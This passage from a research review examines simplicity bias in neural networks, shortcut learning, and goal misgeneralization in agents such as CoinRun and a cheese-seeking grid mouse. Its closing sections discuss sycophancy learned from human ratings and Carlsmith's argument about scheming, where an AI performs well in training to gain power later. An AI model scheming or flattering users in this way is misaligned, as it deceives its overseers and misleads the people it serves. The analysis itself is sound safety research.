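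The difference was large when a complex feature competed with simple ones. Paren combined five short parities, each right 60% of the time, with a parity of up to 14 bits that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures usually failed to use the perfect feature once it reached 10 bits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the MLPs improved, but the Transformers often did worse and never learned the most complex versions.

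Another of Paren's experiments shows that the noisy result of Shah and colleagues does not always hold. It paired an 8-bit parity that was right 85% of the time with a second parity of 6 to 12 bits, whose reliability varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the more reliable feature in every case, even when it was the more complex one. Networks can therefore learn to use a more complex feature when they have enough data and the feature improves accuracy enough. Using the more reliable feature could add up to 15 percentage points of accuracy here, compared with five in the 2020 experiment.

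Marty and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. In their theory, a learner minimizes the length of its rule plus the length of the corrections for the rule's errors. The rule's length is fixed, but the corrections get longer as the number of examples grows, so with enough examples a complex and accurate rule gives the smaller total. They report that networks trained on coloured digits followed the predicted sequence.

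Paren's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and the two used different learning rates and different safeguards against overfitting. All the networks were small, and Paren trained them with Adam, a relative of SGD, because SGD does badly on parities. Some of the Transformers' failures might also disappear with longer training.

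### The reply from Louis's group

Louis's group has answered Shah directly, though briefly. In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues write that excessive simplicity bias "may indeed be an issue" but that Shah's arguments are "mainly about 2nd order effects". The same passage is in the preprint by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*

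The reply depends on distinguishing the first-order question of why networks with so many parameters generalize at all from the second-order question of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well, for example by changing its architecture or training settings. Mingard and colleagues address only the first. They add, citing Shah, that too strong a bias can make complex functions hard to find, but they could not increase the bias of their networks enough to test this.

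The reply is fair for the noisy case. A network that scores 95% where 100% was possible has still generalized well, and the shortfall is about as large as the differences of up to 5% between batch sizes, which Louis's group also treats as second-order. Mingard and colleagues told a referee that they think most second-order improvements come from feature learning, in which training changes a network's internal representation of its inputs, but they left that subject to a separate paper. The infinitely wide networks in much of their theory don't learn features in this sense, so the theory may omit part of what determines which feature a network uses.

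The reply doesn't address robustness, because both of the group's questions are about in-distribution tests. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the digits, their networks fell from perfect performance to roughly chance, which is too large a drop to count as a small correction to good generalization. Improving the ordinary test score wouldn't fix this, because a network can already score 100% without using the photographs. The supplement also mentions shortcut learning as another case where simplicity can do harm, but doesn't relate it to either question.

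## Whether the two are one bias, and what follows for misgeneralization

Louis's group and Shah's group studied different things and judged success on different data.

| | Louis's sense | Shah's sense |
|---|---|---|
| What has the bias | Networks with random parameters | Trained networks |
| What is simple | A whole function | A single feature |
| Measure of simplicity | Compressed length of the function's outputs | Number of straight pieces in the decision boundary |
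| Test data | New data like the training data | Data in which the features no longer agree |

The two findings could still have one cause. Suppose a colour rule and a shape rule both fit every training picture of the swans and bears. On Louis's account, the odds between the two rules stay what they were before training, since the pictures rule out neither. If each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability, a shape rule that is 20 bits more complex than the colour rule is about a million times less likely. Training would then nearly always produce the colour shortcut, and more pictures of the same kind wouldn't help.

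### The case for one bias

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* and support it with experiments. They trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which these cues disagreed. All three kinds of network they tried relied mainly on colour. In two of them, accuracy on the other cues was no better than chance. The third, a standard image classifier called a ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order.

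Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by looking for the smallest ResNet that could memorize the labels based on it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the networks' preferences. Scimeca and colleagues explain the match with the bound on P(f) from Louis's group, reasoning that if simple functions fill more of parameter space, solutions that use simple cues should too.

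They tested this in two indirect ways. First, they took networks that each used one cue, shifted their parameters by random amounts, and retrained them on the ambiguous drawings. Networks that had used colour went back to colour even after large shifts, while networks that had used other cues gradually changed to colour as the shifts grew. Second, they traced a path through parameter space from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, keeping to parameters that fit the training drawings. The networks along this path relied mainly on colour until close to the orientation end.

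Neither test measures P(f). Retraining uses the training method, so it can't separate a bias that training adds from one that random networks already have. A single path covers very little of parameter space. A direct test would draw random networks, keep those that fit the drawings, and count how many use colour.

### The case against

Shah's noisy experiment is harder to explain this way, because the networks apparently memorized exceptions to the linear rule instead of learning a slab feature without exceptions.

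To describe every label, a rule based on the linear feature needs a list of the correct answers for the 10% of examples where that feature is uninformative, at one bit each. With 10,000 examples, the list takes about 1,000 bits. A program that uses a 7-slab feature must specify which number to read and where to make six cuts, which might take 100 bits. A learner looking for the shortest description should therefore switch to a slab feature within about a thousand examples.

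This is an inference from the experiment's design, since Shah and colleagues didn't measure description lengths. A slab rule may also be short in a programming language but complex for a network, as parity is. The slab rule's output alternates as the input changes, so it is more complex than a linear rule by the frequency measure. Paren's networks did learn complex features when they had at least 80,000 examples, which suggests that a large enough dataset can overcome a penalty on complexity. But a function with hundreds of memorized exceptions is complex too, so the penalty on slabs would have to be very heavy.

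Alternatively, training may depart from Louis's prior when a network has to memorize exceptions. Louis's group found a gap between training and random sampling when it randomized some of the labels. SGD may learn the linear feature first and then fit the remaining examples one by one, whereas random sampling has no such order. Running the same comparison on Shah's noisy data would help decide between these explanations. For now, Louis's prior seems enough to explain why a network uses a shortcut that makes no errors, but it may not explain why a network keeps a shortcut that makes some.

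### How much data it takes to give up a shortcut

Marty and colleagues turn the trade-off between a rule and its exceptions into a numerical prediction. For N training examples, the cost of a rule is:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per example to correct its errors

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.1 bits per example to correct its errors, while the robust rule takes 600 bits and needs no corrections. With 1,000 examples, the shortcut needs fewer bits, 200 in total. At 5,000 examples both need 600 bits, and beyond that the robust rule needs fewer. If the shortcut made no errors, as in the main datasets of "The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias", it would stay at 100 bits, and the robust rule would need more bits however much data there was.

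Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than five. The digit's colour also predicted the label, but less reliably than its shape. To estimate how complex each rule was, they trained networks on images in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. They then trained networks on different numbers of the original images, and recorded how many it took for the networks to rely more on the digit's shape than on its colour.

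Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched earlier when colour was less reliable, as the theory predicts, though gradually rather than all at once. This is good evidence for the trade-off in small image classifiers, but weaker evidence for a link to Louis's prior, because a rule's complexity here means how slowly a network learns it, not its compressed length or its probability in a random network.

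More data can also lead networks away from the robust rule. In some experiments, each image carried one of many random watermarks, which predicted the label better than the digit did but took more examples to learn. Networks relied most on the digit with medium-sized training sets and switched to the watermarks with larger ones. Increasing the number of watermarks delayed the switch.

Suppose we add to the earlier example a third rule that takes 2,600 bits to describe but saves 0.05 bits per example compared with the robust rule. The third rule needs the fewest bits in total above 40,000 examples, so the robust rule needs the fewest only between 5,000 and 40,000. In that range, a preference for simplicity keeps the network from using a spurious feature that is more complex than the intended one.

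### From shortcuts to goals

In a system that acts, a shortcut can lead to goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so getting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin.

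According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), Langosco and colleagues suggested that a bias towards simplicity was the main reason for misgeneralization. Elliott and colleagues studied a simpler task, in which a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a grid. Earlier work had shown that if the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner and keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere. Elliott and colleagues put the cheese in the corner in some episodes and at a random location in the others, so that going to the corner often worked but going to the cheese worked better.

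In a typical run, the mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it was on the way, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. If training had stopped at the middle stage, the mouse would have had the wrong goal.

Elliott and colleagues measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby parameter settings perform almost as well as the trained network. Like Louis's P(f), the coefficient depends on how much of parameter space a solution takes up, but it describes only the region around one solution. Across 25 trained networks, the average coefficient rose from 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

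Their theory describes an idealized learner that updates probabilities as it sees more episodes. It favours the simpler behaviour as long as:

difference in complexity > (n / log n) × difference in regret

Here n is the number of episodes, and regret is the average reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. With the measured coefficients of 126 and 329 and an invented regret difference of 0.01, the learner would favour the corner until about 250,000 episodes. As in Marty's account, a learner can at first favour a simple rule that makes mistakes and later abandon it.

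The stages and the rise in complexity were measured, but the theory's explanation of them is less certain, because the mouse learned through SGD, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how SGD relates to their idealized learner. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites the Louis group's comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence for such a relation, but describes the relation as a hypothesis.

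Wang and Murfet also found that training examples can affect which of two rules a network learns, even if both rules label those examples correctly. They trained small Transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets. The training data also fitted a second rule, which only checks for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. On strings with equal numbers but incorrect nesting, 100 networks averaged 31%, so most had learned the counting rule.

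Wang and Murfet then replaced some of the training strings and trained another 100 networks. When the new strings were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, all the networks learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.4%. Strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to 49.7%. They had chosen both kinds of string by estimating how each string would change the complexity of the two solutions. They intended the second kind to make counting more complex, but it worked by making nesting simpler.

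On Louis's account, none of these strings changes the odds between the two exact rules. They could still rule out functions that only approximate one of the rules, which may explain their large effect. Either way, an engineer can't predict which rule a network will learn just by asking which is simpler in the abstract.

### Whether the intended behaviour is simple

Arguments about human values rely more on analogy, because they involve no measurement of how complex the intended behaviour is.

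The hopeful argument concerns language models trained on people's ratings of their answers. These ratings contain mistakes, but if they are close enough to what people want, the simplest rule that fits them may be the intended behaviour, in which case the model would not learn the mistakes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses this possibility and cites Valle Pérez and colleagues in support. It also cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors.

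Whether this works depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose 3% of 10,000 ratings are wrong. If the mistakes are random, recording them takes about 1,900 bits, and no simple change to the rule reduces that number. But if the raters always make the same mistake, such as rewarding answers that agree with them, a short addition to the rule can make most of those bits unnecessary. Harris and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their example of a simple but undesirable habit that feedback can reward is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

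In one experiment, a language model was trained on politically slanted articles. Another AI model scored its even-handedness at 82.0% without this training and 49.8% with it. When the training prompts stated each article's slant and the test prompts asked for no bias, the score was 64.8%. The model therefore learned a systematic error instead of correcting it, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so because the error was simple.

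*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) warns that acting on human values may require many rules, exceptions and subtle distinctions, while a much simpler heuristic could give the right answer in most training cases. Training might then settle on the heuristic even if the intended behaviour would get the best possible score, just as the mouse went to the corner before it learned to find the cheese.

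This could happen, but how likely it is depends on how much more complex the intended behaviour is and how often the heuristic fails in training, and both are unknown. Simplicity doesn't always favour the worse solution. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment in which Transformers first approached a simple solution that generalized and later moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. Pretraining may also help. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model that has already learned about the world from other data needs fewer additional bits to describe a robust rule.

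Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes a similar point about scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training to gain power later. One argument for expecting scheming is that many different long-term goals would motivate it, so training could select a very simple one. Carlsmith cites the measurements from Louis's group as possible evidence that SGD favours simplicity, and finds them more substantive than the theoretical bound. But a capable model will have concepts such as honesty whatever its goal is, and the goal only has to point to one of them. Pointing to one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes only about 50 bits, which is negligible in a model with a trillion parameters. Carlsmith gives scheming a probability of about 25% under certain assumptions about how developers train advanced systems, but places little weight on the simplicity argument.

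Fifty bits is a tiny share of a model's capacity, but it could still be a strong bias. If each bit halves a goal's probability, 50 extra bits make a goal about 10¹⁵ times less likely, and training would not penalize the behavior of a schemer that performs perfectly. But a schemer must also work out when to behave well and when to act on its own goal, and Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of this extra reasoning to outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal. The measurements from Louis's group can't establish which effect is larger, because the group compared functions on small yes-or-no tasks and simple classification problems, not goals inside a language model.
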